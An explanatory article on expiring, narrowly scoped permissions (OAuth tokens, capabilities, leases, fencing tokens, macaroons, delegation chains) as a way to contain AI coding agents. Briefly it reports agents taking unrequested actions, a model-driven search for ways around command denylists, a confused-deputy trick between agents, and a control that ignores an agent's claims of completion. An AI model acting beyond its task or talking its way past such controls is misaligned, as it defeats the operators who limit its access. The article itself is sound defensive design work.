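# Expiring, narrowly scoped permissions as a safety design: leases, short-lived credentials, and fixed versus sliding time limits

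## What an expiring authorisation is

An expiring authorisation is a permission that ends by itself at a stated time. For example, a hotel's front desk sets a key card to stop opening the door on the morning of departure, so nobody has to chase the guest to get it back. Computer systems have used such permissions for decades. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes passwords with an expiry date or a limit on the number of uses, which shorten the useful life of a stolen password. Engineers of distributed systems call a permission of this kind a lease, and its rights end on time without anyone sending a message.

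### From the grant to the check

An authorisation, or permission, is a decision that a party may do certain things. A credential is the data, such as a token, key or certificate, that a program presents to show that somebody made the decision. The decision can change while the credential stays the same, so treating the two as the same thing, as people often do, is usually but not always harmless.

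Suppose a woman wants a travel-planning app to read her calendar. She could give the app her password, but then it could do anything she can do until she changed the password. OAuth 2.0, a protocol that web services use for this problem, replaces the password with a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes the exchange. The app asks for her permission. When she approves, the app receives a record of her approval, which it sends to an authorization server in exchange for an access token. The app includes the token in its request for her calendar, and the calendar server validates the token and sends the entries.

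The authorization server is the issuer, the party that grants the permission (here with her approval). The app is the holder, the party that uses the permission. The calendar server is the verifier, the party that checks the permission at each use.

The token has a scope, meaning the resources, actions and conditions that the permission covers, and a duration. In Jones and Hardt's sample response, the duration is 3,600 seconds, so the token's time to live (TTL), the length of time from issue to expiry, is one hour. If the app presents that token in the sixty-first minute, the verifier refuses the request and returns an error with the explanation that the token expired. The app may then request a new token and try again. A request that needs wider rights than the token gives produces a different error, so a developer can tell an expired permission from one that was too narrow.

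Tokens of this kind are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, with no proof of identity. The calendar server cannot tell the app from a thief who copied the app's token. The duration matters in large part because a thief's access lasts only as long as the token does. An attacker therefore has a reason to change the end time, and Jones and Hardt list tokens altered to extend their validity among the threats. One defence is a digital signature over the contents, which the verifier can check. Another is to put only an unguessable reference to a record in the token, though the verifier may then have to contact the issuer to look up the record.

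The gap between a decision and its data appears in current standards work. Many OAuth systems also give the app a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server tell the app both when the refresh token expires and when the user's authorisation does, as the two times can differ. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), still a draft in October 2026, would replace the 2012 text but keep the purpose of giving an application limited access with the owner's approval.

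### Access lists and capabilities

Designers have two ways to let a verifier decide whether to grant access. They can keep an access-control list at the resource, naming everyone who may enter. A shop clerk uses such a list when looking up a customer's name among those with credit. Or they can give the holder a capability, which itself carries the right to enter. A door key works this way, because the lock opens for any matching key, whoever holds it.

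Both arrangements can express the same permissions. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, draw a table with resources down the side and four named parties across the top. The row for a storage bucket is the bucket's access list, under which two parties may read it, one may read and write, and one may do neither. The column under one party's name is her set of capabilities, which let her read and write the bucket and a chat channel but not open a shared folder.

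A capability is an unforgeable credential that both names a resource and grants stated actions on it. The word dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for computers that run many people's programs at once. Every computation ran with a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write to or execute it. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a few older machines, including Burroughs computers, already had similar addressing, but nobody had called it by that name. Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves the presenter's right to an object.

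The difference between lists and capabilities that matters for expiry is how hard a permission is to take back. An owner can remove a name from a list and the next check will fail, but copies of a capability may exist where the owner cannot find them. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user, Doe, who lets another user, Smith, read a segment of memory and then realises that it contains something confidential. In a simple capability system, Doe cannot disable the copy that Smith has stored, or any that Smith has passed on. He can destroy the segment, but that also cuts off everyone he still trusts. Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy is indirection, in which the capability leads to an intermediate entry that Doe controls, and he can cut the connection there.

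The problem is much the same half a century later. Subramanian and Sengupta judge that if a service can check a token entirely offline, cancelling the token early is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. A service that reports whether a token is still valid makes cancelling easier but adds a network trip to each transaction, which they think is worthwhile in most cases. An end date written into the token needs neither an intermediate entry nor a network trip, and it applies to every copy, including those nobody knows about.

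Most real systems mix the two approaches. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a system would typically use a list where people interact with it, and that the guard holding the list would issue temporary tickets for the faster machinery underneath to accept. OAuth works in nearly the same way, with the authorization server as the guard and the access token as the ticket.

### Least privilege, in scope and in time

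The standard reason for limiting even an honest holder's permissions is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder hold that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They were thinking mainly of accidents and errors. A program that cannot write to a file cannot corrupt it by mistake, and if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

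The principle applies to how long a program holds its privileges as well as to their scope, because its wording refers to a job, and a job ends. Engineers usually read it as a rule about scope. If a program has exactly the right privileges at two o'clock and finishes its work at three, it has too many at five. A designer can get scope right and duration wrong by granting a very narrow permission that never expires, or do the reverse by granting a sweeping one that lasts ten minutes.

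Standing access is permission that a party holds all the time, whether or not a task needs it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, reports that many companies give their AI agents standing access. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending mail or querying a database. The company gives the agent a fixed set of credentials at the start, enough for anything its role might require. Companies settled for standing access with human staff because nobody could work out new permissions for every task.

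Noyan also tried to measure the excess, using 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the minimum it needed out of fifteen permissions. Compared with granting all fifteen, limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the exposed permissions, weighted by risk. When a classifier also read each task and predicted its needs, the share rose to 84.4%. A single task therefore does not need most of what a role allows. The second figure somewhat overstates the method's success, because it includes permissions that the classifier removed by mistake, and on about a fifth of the test tasks the classifier withheld something the task required. The experiment tested only the scope of permissions, not their duration. Noyan notes that existing tools for just-in-time access already limit duration. An employee or a program requests a credential, a person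 or an approval process agrees, and the credential lasts for a set period. Those tools do not work out from the task which permissions it needs.

### Two ways for a permission to end

Revocation means explicitly ending a permission before it expires. For it to work, someone has to notice that the permission should end and act on it, and the news has to reach every verifier that would otherwise accept the credential. Any of these steps can fail. The employee who knew about the key may have left, the request to cancel it may be stuck in a queue, or a server may be offline when the message goes out.

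A verifier needs only a clock to enforce expiry. At each use, it compares the current time with the end time and refuses if the end time has passed. The permission therefore ends even if the issuer has crashed or the network between them is down. The verifier's clock must be roughly right, and the verifier must make the comparison every time. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the answer may have changed.

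A forgotten permission stays in force if only revocation can end it, but ends on its own if it has an expiry. This makes expiry the safe default, and it agrees with another principle from the 1975 paper, that there should be no access unless someone has established permission for it.

The reasoning behind that principle also applies to time limits. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a mechanism for granting access usually causes a wrongful refusal, which people discover quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice. Similarly, if a team forgets to extend a permission that a program still needs, the program stops and somebody complains, perhaps within minutes. If the team forgets to cancel a permission that nobody needs, nothing stops working, and the permission can stay valid for years until the wrong person finds it.

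Refusing by default can stop an important program at a bad time, such as a payment system at three in the morning. A holder whose permission has expired needs reauthorisation, which is a new decision by the issuer to grant it again, and a person or system has to be available to make that decision.

### A coding agent that deploys one service

For example, a company might run an online shop as twenty separate services, such as search, checkout and delivery. It uses a coding agent, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands. The agent has fixed a bug in the checkout service and needs to deploy the new version (put it into live use). At 14:00 a developer looks at the fix and decides that the agent may deploy checkout during the next thirty minutes. The company's credential service is the issuer, the agent is the holder, and the system that installs new versions is the verifier.

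The developer makes the same decision whatever the company's security design, but what the agent holds depends heavily on that design. With standing access, the agent has had a deployment key since the company set it up. The alternative is to give the agent a capability lease, which is a capability that is limited in scope and expires by itself.

| | Standing access | Capability lease |
|---|---|---|
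| Services the agent can deploy | All twenty | Checkout |
| Other rights | Reading the customer database, changing network settings | None |
| End time | None | 14:30 |
| Who can use a stolen copy | Anyone | Anyone until 14:30, or nobody if the verifier demands proof of identity |
| What it takes to keep access after the task | Nothing | A request and a fresh decision |

The lease could be a signed token, as Subramanian and Sengupta propose for agents. The token contains the agent's identity, the identity of whoever granted the right, the target resource, and the limits on its use, including an expiry date. The verifier may also require the agent to prove that it controls the agent identity in the token, for instance by signing a random string with its private key. Someone who copies the token then can't use it without that key.

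Suppose the deployment succeeds at 14:12 and the lease stays usable for another eighteen minutes. Those eighteen minutes are the exposure, the time (or the number of actions) for which a permission stays usable after it should have ended. Software can do a good deal in that time, but the lease still limits the exposure, which the standing key does not.

A rough way to compare the two limits is to count service-hours, where one service-hour means the agent can deploy one service for one hour. Over a thirty-day month, the standing key gives 20 × 720 = 14,400 service-hours. Limiting the key only to checkout leaves 720, and limiting it only to half an hour leaves 10. Applying both limits leaves the 0.5 service-hours that the developer agreed to. The comparison is crude, because an hour of access to checkout could do far more damage than an hour of access to search, and a month with many deployments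 would need many leases. But for a task this short, the time limit reduces access more than the scope limit does.

At 14:25 the agent is still deploying small corrections to checkout. Its permission could end at 14:30, the time the issuer set at the start (a fixed window), or each deployment could move the end time another thirty minutes ahead (a sliding window).

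## How a lease works

Leases began as a way to keep copies of files up to date. Some workstations of the 1980s had no disks and fetched every file from a shared server. A workstation ran faster if it kept copies of the files it fetched (a cache), but a copy went out of date when somebody changed the original. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed that the server grant the right to use a copy for a few seconds at a time.

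Gray and Cheriton wanted to replace two designs, both used in the Andrew file system. In the prototype, a workstation checked with the server each time it opened a file, and as the system grew, the checks overloaded the server. In the later version, the server was meant to notify workstations of any change, which took far fewer messages. But if the server could not reach a workstation, it let the change go ahead, and the workstation might use old data until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Gray and Cheriton treat the first design as a lease with a term of zero and the second as a lease with an endless term, and they examine the terms in between.

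### The protocol

Their example is a workstation that somebody uses to write documents with LaTeX, a typesetting program stored on the server. With times added, it goes like this:

1. At 0 seconds the workstation fetches the program. The server sends the file with a ten-second lease, which is a promise that nobody will change the file during that time unless this workstation approves.
2. At 5 seconds the user runs LaTeX again. The workstation uses its copy and sends no message.
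3. At 12 seconds the user runs it a third time. The lease has expired, so the workstation asks the server for an extension. The server grants another ten seconds, and would send a new copy if the file had changed.
4. At 15 seconds an administrator installs a new version. The server holds the change back and asks every workstation with an unexpired lease to approve. Each workstation discards its own copy before it approves.
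5. If every workstation approves, the server makes the change at once. If one does not answer, the server waits for that workstation's lease to run out, at 22 seconds in this case, and then makes the change.

The lease had a fixed time limit. The run at 5 seconds did not extend it, and the server was not notified of it. To keep its rights past the limit, the workstation had to request an extension, which the server could have refused. The server grants no new leases on a file while a change is waiting, because otherwise a few busy readers could delay a writer forever.

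### Acting without the holder

The lease is useful because, in the fifth step, the server can make the change safely without any message from the missing workstation. This works whether the workstation has crashed or is running normally behind a broken network cable, two cases that look the same from the server.

*Performance and Fault-Tolerance in a Cache for Distributed File Service* (Gray, 1990) reduces the protocol to two conditions. The server must not change a file while anyone with an unexpired lease on it has yet to approve the change. A workstation may use its copy only if it holds a lease on the file and has not approved a change since it got the copy. Each side can meet its condition without exchanging messages, the server by waiting and the workstation by not using its copy, so losing messages, even all of them, can slow the system down but cannot make it behave incorrectly.

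A server that crashes and restarts has a related problem, since it must honour leases it no longer remembers. It could write every lease to disk, but Gray and Cheriton think the extra work is rarely worthwhile. The server can instead store only the longest term it has granted and refuse all changes for that long after it restarts. Gray expects that in many systems the restart itself takes longer than this term.

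Sometimes the server does better to let leases expire than to ask for approval. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, commands and libraries that everyone uses accounted for almost half the reads and none of the writes. If hundreds of workstations hold leases on such a file, a request for approval brings a flood of replies, and probably at least one workstation is switched off, so the server has to wait for its lease to expire anyway. Gray and Cheriton instead have the server broadcast an extension to all workstations at regular intervals. When somebody wants to change one of these files, the server leaves the lease that covers it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to run out, so it doesn't need a list of who holds them.

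Leases can delay changes to a file. If a workstation holding a lease crashes or cannot be reached, it can hold up a change for a whole term, even if it stopped using the file seconds earlier. Shorter terms reduce this delay but require more requests for extensions, so the choice of term depends on how much traffic those requests create.

### How long the holder really has

The holder always gets a little less time than the server grants, because the lease takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton give the effective term as

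t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term the server grants, and t_c is the part of it the holder can safely use. A message spends time m_prop on the network, and each machine takes time m_proc to process it. The processing time counts twice because one machine sends the message and another receives it. The allowance for clock error is ε. The maximum with zero keeps t_c from going negative.

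Gray's thesis gives typical values of 1 millisecond for m_prop, 0.25 milliseconds for m_proc and 100 milliseconds for ε. With these values, a ten-second lease gives the holder 10 − 0.0015 − 0.1 = 9.8985 usable seconds, and nearly all the lost time is ε, the allowance for clocks. A 100-millisecond lease would give the holder no usable time, yet the server would still have to consult the holder or wait for the lease to expire before changing the file, so Gray and Cheriton prefer a term of zero to a very short one.

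### The cost in messages

Suppose N workstations each read R times a second and write W times a second, at random moments, and S of them hold a copy of a file whenever somebody changes it. The server then handles about

2NR / (1 + R·t_c) + NSW

messages a second to keep the copies correct. The first part is the cost of extensions. Each extension takes two messages, a request and a reply. It covers the read that prompted it and the R·t_c further reads that the workstation makes before the lease expires, so the two messages serve 1 + R·t_c reads. The second part is the cost of approvals. For each write the server broadcasts one request and receives S − 1 replies, since the writer need not approve its own change, and that makes S messages. If nobody else has a copy, the server needs no approvals and the second part disappears.

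Gray and Cheriton took their figures from a workstation recompiling part of V, their experimental operating system. The workstation made 0.864 reads a second. With a lease term of zero, every read needs a check, and each check takes two messages, which makes 2 × 0.864 = 1.73 messages a second. With a ten-second term, the workstation makes about 8.64 more reads before the lease runs out, so each check covers about 9.64 reads and the checking traffic falls to 1/9.64, or about 10%, of the zero-term level.

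Checking was only part of the server's work. At a term of zero it made up 30% of the server's traffic, and cutting the 30 to about 3 brings the total from 100 down to 73. An endless lease would bring it to 70. The ten-second lease is therefore within 4.5% of the best that any lease could achieve, and it still limits the wait for a dead workstation to ten seconds. The same arithmetic for other terms, ignoring the small difference between t_s and t_c, shows how quickly the benefit runs out:

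| Term | Checking traffic left | Total traffic above an endless lease | Longest wait for a dead workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 43% | None |
| 1 second | 54% | 23% | 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 4.5% | 10 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 4% | 1.6% | 30 seconds |
| Endless | None | None | No limit |

Lengthening a lease from ten seconds to thirty triples the longest possible wait and cuts traffic by about 3%. A lease that never expires cuts traffic slightly more but removes the guarantee.

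Gray and Cheriton calculate that a ten-second term cuts total traffic by 20% compared with a term of zero, even if ten workstations hold each file that somebody changes. They define a benefit factor, α = 2R/(SW), which is roughly the ratio of reading to writing, scaled down for sharing. If α is 1 or less, no term reduces the load, because the approvals take more messages than the leases save. If α is above 1, a lease reduces the load once t_c exceeds 1/(R(α − 1)). With the rates in Gray's thesis, 1.44 reads and 0.0399 writes a second, and ten sharers, α is about 7.2 and this threshold is roughly a tenth of a second.

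The evidence for these numbers is limited. The trace came from a single workstation, so it included no file sharing between users, and the curves for sharing come from the formula alone. A later review, emptysqua.re's *Leases*, says that a modern journal would not accept an evaluation so many steps removed from a running system. But the formula did roughly match a simulation based on the trace, and where they differed, short leases did better in the simulation because real programs read files in bursts. In Gray's later trace, which had the higher read rate, about 5% of the checking traffic remained with ten-second leases and 2% with thirty-second leases. The ten-second figure applies to one pattern of file use in the 1980s and to the goal of reducing messages, which has little to do with how long a stolen credential should work.

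### Which clock errors are dangerous

The server and the holder each measure the lease with their own clock. The protocol is safe as long as the holder stops before the server acts, so a clock error matters only if it makes the holder stop too late or the server act too early.

If the server's clock runs fast, the server treats the lease as expired too early and changes the file while the holder is still using its copy. A slow clock at the holder has the same effect. If it loses one second in every ten, it takes 11.1 real seconds to count off a ten-second lease, and for the last 1.1 seconds the holder may be using an outdated copy. A slow server clock or a fast holder clock is harmless, because the holder only stops too early and requests an extension it did not yet need, which adds a few messages.

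If the server sends the length of the lease instead of its end time, only the speed of the clocks matters, not the time of day they show. Gray and Cheriton require just a known limit on how far the clocks drift apart.

Newer systems include the same margin more explicitly. In *Bodega* (2025), a design for reading replicated data, the holder stops slightly before the agreed time, and a grantor that receives no message waits until slightly after it. In *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026), Trencséni calculates how large the margin must be when a majority of machines grants the lease together. If every clock runs within a fraction ρ of the true rate, each grantor must wait at least (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as long as the holder may act. With clocks that are wrong by up to 1%, a holder that may act for seven seconds needs grantors that wait 7.15 seconds.

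The order in which the two sides start their timers also matters. *LeaseGuard* (2025) applies leases to Raft, a method for keeping identical logs on several servers under one leader. The leader starts its timer when it creates an entry, before any other server can copy the entry and start its own timer, so the leader's timer runs out first. If a new leader is to keep using its predecessor's lease, the servers need clocks with a known maximum error, because with timers alone two successive new leaders may calculate different end times for that lease.

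A clock can also jump. Kleppmann (2016) describes this danger in Redlock, a method of locking in which a client holds the lock if at least three of five servers grant it. Suppose one client gets the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, C treats the lock as expired, and a second client gets it from C, D and E. Both clients then act as the only holder. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), replied to this criticism. Kleppmann granted that the reply made some good points but still concluded that Redlock is unsafe wherever an error would do real damage.

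Even with good clocks, people get these protocols wrong. The original PaxosLease appeared in 2012, and two open-source databases used it. When Trencséni checked it by machine, he found subtle bugs in both the published description and the code. One bug allowed two machines to own the lease at once if a single grantor restarted while the holder was renewing it.

### Who enforces the end time

Gray and Cheriton's guarantee assumes that no machine has a Byzantine failure, in which it behaves arbitrarily instead of just stopping, for example by sending false messages or ignoring the protocol. This is the paper's most important assumption for security, because the workstation enforces the time limit on itself. The server never sees the reads that a workstation makes from its own copy, so it cannot refuse them. If somebody altered the workstation's software to ignore the end time, the workstation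 could keep using its copy after the lease expired.

Trusting the lease holder to obey the expiry was reasonable for a file cache. A workstation that ignores its expired lease mostly harms its own user, who sees an old file, and the same organisation usually runs both the workstation and the file server. Trencséni's protocol, 37 years later, still assumes that no process is Byzantine. That assumption is much less reasonable when the holder is a thief with a copied token, or any program that could achieve something by continuing after its permission expires.

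The verifier of a security credential checks the end time on its own clock, so it doesn't have to trust the holder to stop on time. The coding agent's permission to deploy checkout therefore ends at 14:30 even if the agent's clock is wrong or its software ignores the limit.

With credentials, the system relies on the verifier to enforce the time limit, which reverses the dangerous clock error. A slow server clock was harmless in the file cache, but a verifier with a slow clock accepts credentials after they should have expired. A verifier with a fast clock rejects them too early, which is safe but may interrupt legitimate work. If the issuer writes an end time into the credential, the issuer's clock also matters, because a clock that is ten minutes ahead gives the holder ten extra minutes.

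A lease's time limit has no force unless something checks it. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google system that gives out locks that depend on leases, typically to settle which of several servers is in charge. The locks are advisory, so a program can open a file without holding its lock, and holding the lock does not keep other programs out. Google's engineers chose this partly because the locks often protected things in other services, which they would have had to modify to enforce the locks. They also judged that a buggy or malicious program had many other ways to corrupt data. Their reasoning may well be right inside one company's data centre, but advisory locks would be an odd choice for a permission system.

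### The holder that wakes up late

An honest holder with a perfect clock can still act after its lease has ended. In Kleppmann's example, a program takes a lease on a file in shared storage so that it can read the file, change it and write it back. The program freezes after reading but before writing. Many programming languages pause programs to reclaim unused memory, usually for a moment but occasionally for minutes. During the freeze, the lease expires, and a second program takes it and writes its own version of the file. The first program then resumes with no indication that it was paused, and overwrites the second program's work. Kleppmann notes that the database HBase once had this bug.

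A program can still write after its lease expires even if it checks the clock just before writing, because it may freeze between the check and the write. Choosing a language without such pauses doesn't prevent this, because the operating system can suspend the program for other reasons, and the network can delay a request after the program has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

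Kleppmann's fix is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lock service grants the lease. The first program receives 33 and the second receives 34, and each sends its number with every write. Once the storage server has accepted a write with 34, it refuses any write with a lower number, so when the first program resumes and sends its write with 33, the file doesn't change. This requires the storage server to check the numbers. etcd, a data store that also offers locks of this kind, includes two small programs that demonstrate the bug and the fix.

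Chubby had the same mechanism ten years earlier under another name. A lock holder can ask for a "sequencer", a string that includes a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. A server that receives a request with an out-of-date sequencer is supposed to reject it. For servers that cannot check sequencers, Chubby has a cruder defence. If a holder fails without releasing its lock, Chubby stops anyone else from taking the lock for up to a further minute, in the hope that any late requests arrive in that time. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a 90-second delay like GitHub's would outlast the wait.

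A server that stores only the highest number it has received will still accept the late write with 33 if that write arrives after the second program has taken the lease but before the second program has sent its first request with 34. Chubby lets a server prevent this by checking the sequencer against the current state of the lock.

Fencing and expiry also serve different purposes. A fencing token has no end time, so 33 stays valid until a request arrives with a higher number. That suits a lock, which is meant to stop two programs from interfering with each other, but not a permission. If the coding agent freezes at 14:29 and resumes at 15:10, and no other agent has asked to deploy checkout in the meantime, a verifier that checks only the numbers will allow the deployment. A verifier that checks whether the permission has expired when the request arrives will refuse it, however long the agent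 was frozen and whatever time the agent last read from the clock. When several agents take turns at the same service, the verifier needs both checks, because one agent may finish early and hand over to another before its own permission expires.

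## Limiting what a permission covers

Even when a verifier checks the end time on every request, a lot can go wrong before a token expires. Suppose the company gave its coding agent a thirty-minute token with all the rights of the old standing key: twenty services, the customer database and the network settings. A program that reads 1,000 customer records a second could copy 1.8 million of them by 14:30, and it could delete the database with a single request, and the token's expiry would undo neither. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives sending an email as the simplest example of an action that nobody can reverse.

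Counting service-hours in the checkout example made the time limit look like the stronger of the two limits, because it treated harm as proportional to time, even though a harmful action can take one second. A short time limit mainly makes a stolen token less likely to still work when somebody tries it, such as a thief who finds a copy a week later. It does very little to stop a holder from doing harm during the task itself, because the token has to work then.

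Agents sometimes go outside their task even without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and reports that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the surveyed papers on access control dealt with this.

### Resource, action, conditions and audience

Tallam's definition of a capability has four parts: a resource, an operation on it, a set of constraints that the action must satisfy, and a time to live. The first three belong to the scope. The scope should also include an audience, which is the one service that will accept the credential. For the permission to deploy checkout, the parts might look like this:

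| Part of the scope | What the lease allows | A request it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The checkout service | Deploying search |
| Action | Installing a new version | Deleting the service |
| Conditions | Only versions that have passed the automated tests | Installing an untested version |
| Audience | The deployment system | Presenting the token to the customer database |

A permission to run shell commands hardly limits an agent, because a shell command can read a file, delete it or send it across the internet. Some teams respond with a denylist of forbidden commands. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a project that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 denylists from GitHub. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. There are too many ways to write the same command for a denylist to cover, so it is much safer to list what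 the agent may do.

Conditions limit a permission by details that the resource and the action don't specify, such as the network address a request comes from or the amount of money it spends. They can also depend on what the agent has already done. In one of Tallam's examples, an agent that has read confidential material loses the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session, although either action alone would be fine.

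Noyan tested conditions of this kind in the study of 600 written tasks. Three rules removed one permission from a risky pair, for instance web access from a task that could also read the database, unless company policy authorised the department to use both. When a classifier had already narrowed the permissions to the task, the rules removed nothing. Without the classifier, they reduced the risk-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions, and the rules applied to them only because the department's list contained both. A verifier that waited until the agent tried to use the second permission should avoid nearly all of these refusals, but Noyan has not tested this.

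The audience matters because any service that receives a bearer token could present it to another service. If the agent used the same token for the deployment system and an outside bug-finding service, anyone who broke into the outside service could deploy checkout. If each audience had a separate token, the deployment system would refuse the token stolen from the outside service.

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) describe an OAuth exchange in which an attacker can substitute a token meant for another application. The receiving application is supposed to check each token's audience, the application it is meant for, but they note that implementations frequently ignore such security guidelines.

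### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

An agent that splits its work among other agents should give each one a permission with less scope or less time than its own. Restricting a permission this way before passing it on is called attenuation. The agent could ask the issuer for a new, narrower token each time, but that takes extra messages and fails when the issuer is down. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons, a kind of bearer token, so that the holder can narrow them without contacting the issuer.

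Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a function H that takes a secret key and a piece of text and produces a short string. Only someone with the key can compute the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the key. The string is the macaroon's signature and the key for hashing the next restriction.

Suppose the company's credential service and deployment system share a secret root key, K, and the lease for checkout now also lets the agent read checkout's logs. At 14:15 the agent needs a sub-agent to watch those logs for five minutes. The sub-agent needs permission to read the logs but not to deploy.

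| Who adds it | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Credential service | A random identifier | s₀ = H(K, text) |
| Credential service | Service is checkout | s₁ = H(s₀, text) |
| Credential service | Action is deploy or read logs | s₂ = H(s₁, text) |
| Credential service | Time is before 14:30 | s₃ = H(s₂, text) |
| Deploying agent | Action is read logs | s₄ = H(s₃, text) |
| Deploying agent | Time is before 14:20 | s₅ = H(s₄, text) |

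The deploying agent's own macaroon contains the identifier, the first three restrictions and s₃, but not the earlier signatures. The agent narrows it without involving the credential service, by computing s₄ and then s₅ and giving the sub-agent the identifier, all five restrictions and s₅.

When the sub-agent asks to read the logs at 14:17, the deployment system starts from K, recomputes the six signatures in order and compares the last one with s₅. It then checks the request against all five restrictions, and the request satisfies them. A request to deploy would have a valid signature but fail the restriction that allows only reading logs. Any request at 14:21 would fail the last restriction.

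The sub-agent cannot widen its macaroon. If it deletes the last restriction, it has to supply s₄, which it cannot work out from s₅. If it changes 14:20 to 14:50, the deployment system computes a different final signature and refuses the request. It can add "time is before 18:00" with a valid signature, but a request must satisfy every restriction, so the 14:20 limit still applies. Madden (2024) describes the same rule in an OAuth system that accepts macaroons, where the earliest expiry applies, whether it is the original or one a holder added.

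Narrowing also takes little computing time. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one keyed hash and 458 for a public-key signature. An agent could easily use a separate macaroon for every subtask.

The drawback of this speed is that only a service that knows K can check a macaroon, and anyone who knows K can make one with any rights, so the company cannot share K widely. The signed tokens that Subramanian and Sengupta propose avoid this problem because a service can check them with a public key. On the other hand, a macaroon made with the deployment system's key is useless at any service that lacks the key, which limits its audience without a separate restriction.

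A less obvious weakness is that a macaroon begins with full access and each restriction removes some of it, so anything nobody thought to restrict remains allowed. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that offers only reading and later adds a delete operation. Macaroons issued before the change may not restrict operations, so their holders could delete files. They propose that the service either refuse the new operation to old macaroons or write its version into each macaroon from the start.

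### The child's limits and the parent's

Tallam states the general rule for a chain of delegation, in which a person authorises an agent, that agent authorises another, and so on. If Kᵢ is the set of capabilities at step i and τᵢ is the time to live of a capability in it, then at every step

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ and τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

so the child's capabilities are a subset of the parent's and have no longer to live. The system rejects a delegation that breaks the rule as malformed, so no policy can make an exception.

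The second condition compares times to live, which are durations, so a sub-agent's permission can meet it and still end later than its parent's. Suppose the deploying agent's lease runs from 14:00 to 14:30, and at 14:25 it gives a sub-agent a twenty-minute permission. Twenty is less than thirty, so the condition holds, but the sub-agent's permission would run until 14:45, fifteen minutes after its parent's had ended. Tallam's design prevents this by taking the intersection of all the capability sets in the chain at each use, leaving out expired capabilities. At 14:30 the parent's capability expires, so the intersection no longer contains the right to deploy.

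That works only if the verifier can see the whole chain. If the verifier sees just the child's token, the system must compare end times when the parent delegates. With tᵢ as the time of each grant, the condition becomes

tᵢ₊₁ + τᵢ₊₁ ≤ tᵢ + τᵢ

and the sub-agent gets at most five minutes. A macaroon satisfies this automatically, because the parent's end time stays in the child's list of restrictions.

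Tallam's subset rule presumably means that the child's capability must allow nothing that the parent's does not. Read literally, it would forbid shortening a capability's time to live. The time to live is part of the capability, so cutting it from thirty minutes to ten produces a different capability, which is not in the parent's set. Tallam argues for these properties without a formal proof, though a reference implementation of the core followed the subset rule in every trial.

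The intersection also helps when the sub-agent has strong permissions of its own. If a log-reading agent belongs to the operations team and is allowed to restart any service, a weaker agent could trick it into restarting one on its behalf, a problem security researchers call the confused deputy. Under Tallam's rule, while the log-reading agent works for the weaker agent, it can use only the permissions that everyone in the chain has.

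Sometimes it is unclear whether one permission is narrower than another. In an example from Subramanian and Sengupta, a coordinating agent has a $5,000 holiday budget and gives $1,500 of it to an agent that books flights. Any service can confirm that 1,500 is less than 5,000. But whether permission to change a booking is narrower than permission to make one depends on the service, and Subramanian and Sengupta accept that each field needs its own definition of the comparison.

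The rule also compares each child only with its parent, not with the other children. The coordinator has four sub-agents, for flights, hotels, restaurants and local transport. If it gave each a $1,500 limit, every token would pass the check, and the sub-agents could together commit $6,000. Limiting the total amount or the number of actions requires a running count in one place.

### Permissions that outlive their subtask

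An agent may need a permission for only one part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for a permission that an agent still has after the subtask that justified it has ended. To address this, the paper proposes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and checks each request.

In the main example, the agent has to carry a new timeout setting from one file of a program into a second. At first it can use only the first file, that file's tests and the command that runs them. When it requests the second file, PORTICO grants the request because the task's written contract lists that file among those the agent may request. PORTICO gives the agent handles, which are references that work only for stated actions on stated files. After the agent edits the second file and the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles and refuses any attempt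 to reuse them. The agent still has the second file's name in its conversation and keeps its access to the first file.

The signal that ends the permission has to come from somewhere the agent does not control. PORTICO launches the tests itself and ignores a message from the model that the subtask is complete. The model also cannot reopen a closed permission by asking persuasively. Reopening it requires a new event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase of work, so it counts as a reauthorisation.

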